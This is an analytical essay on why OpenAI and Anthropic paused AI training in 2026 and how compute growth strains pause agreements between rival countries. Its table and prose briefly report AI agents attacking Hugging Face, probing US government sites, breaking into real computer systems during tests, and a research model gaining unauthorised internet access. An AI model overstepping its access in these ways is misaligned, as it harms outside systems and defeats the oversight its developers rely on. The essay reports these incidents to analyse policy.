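In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to stop some training, and neither gave a shortage of chips, power, money or data as a reason.

| Announced | What stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold | the Hugging Face attack by its own agents, and signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability |
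| Anthropic, 31 August | higher-risk reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests |
| OpenAI, late September | training of its most capable models, for 11 days | a research model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic, 30 November | pretraining of its next model, from November until at least January | to improve security and alignment first |

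The August entries come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The September pause, which ended on 1 October, lasted 11 days according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the November delay.

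These are the companies' own explanations, and both companies had an interest in looking careful. The dates support OpenAI's account, because its pauses followed incidents and ended after it had made repairs. Anthropic had just raised a record sum, so money wasn't the obstacle. But Patel had said in March that the company was short of compute, and chips that aren't pretraining a model can serve paying customers, so Anthropic may have given up less by delaying than it appears.

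More power, chips, capital or data would not have brought the paused runs forward. Safety work also uses compute. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the model use it covers, so a company short of chips has to choose between monitoring and other work.

So far, pauses in training have caused small delays compared with the waits for turbines or factories. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, six weeks of growth is a factor of about 1.2. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to pause again, but says the September pause hurt its competitive position. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI wants common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind faster ones. Companies can't simply agree to slow down,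 because competition law might treat that as a cartel.

Amodei has proposed putting limits into law. According to UA.News, he considered a cap on the compute that companies use to improve AI, but preferred a ban on training or releasing models above set capability levels without matching safeguards. Such a ban would apply whichever input is scarce, but it would require reliable tests of what a model can do, and inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can measure capabilities.

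### What keeps growing during a pause

A long pause in AI training becomes harder to maintain because the supply of compute keeps growing during it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for a pause between two rival countries. It tests proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would declare their compute, let inspectors count chips and train models only in audited data centres.

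In Gan's example, the second country is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After both have paused for two years, the extra compute would let it close the same gap in under six months. Each country then has less time to discover and respond to a secret training run, so it needs more monitoring. At about month 19, monitoring costs one of the countries more than the agreement is worth to it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about month 32, but if the cost doubles, the countries never reach an agreement.

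Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which means it grows fourfold a year. OpenAI's compute has grown about that fast, but world sales of AI compute have grown only about 2.5-fold a year. If Gan's equations use that slower rate and the payoffs stay the same, the agreement lasts until roughly month 27 to 31. If compute didn't grow at all, the time to respond wouldn't shrink.

A treaty could therefore last longer if it also limited additions to whichever input was holding back scaling. In a country with unused chips and no spare power, a cap on new chips would do little, while a cap on new power would hold compute roughly steady until the country installed more efficient chips. Gan's dates depend on assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, so they are much less certain than the direction of the effect.
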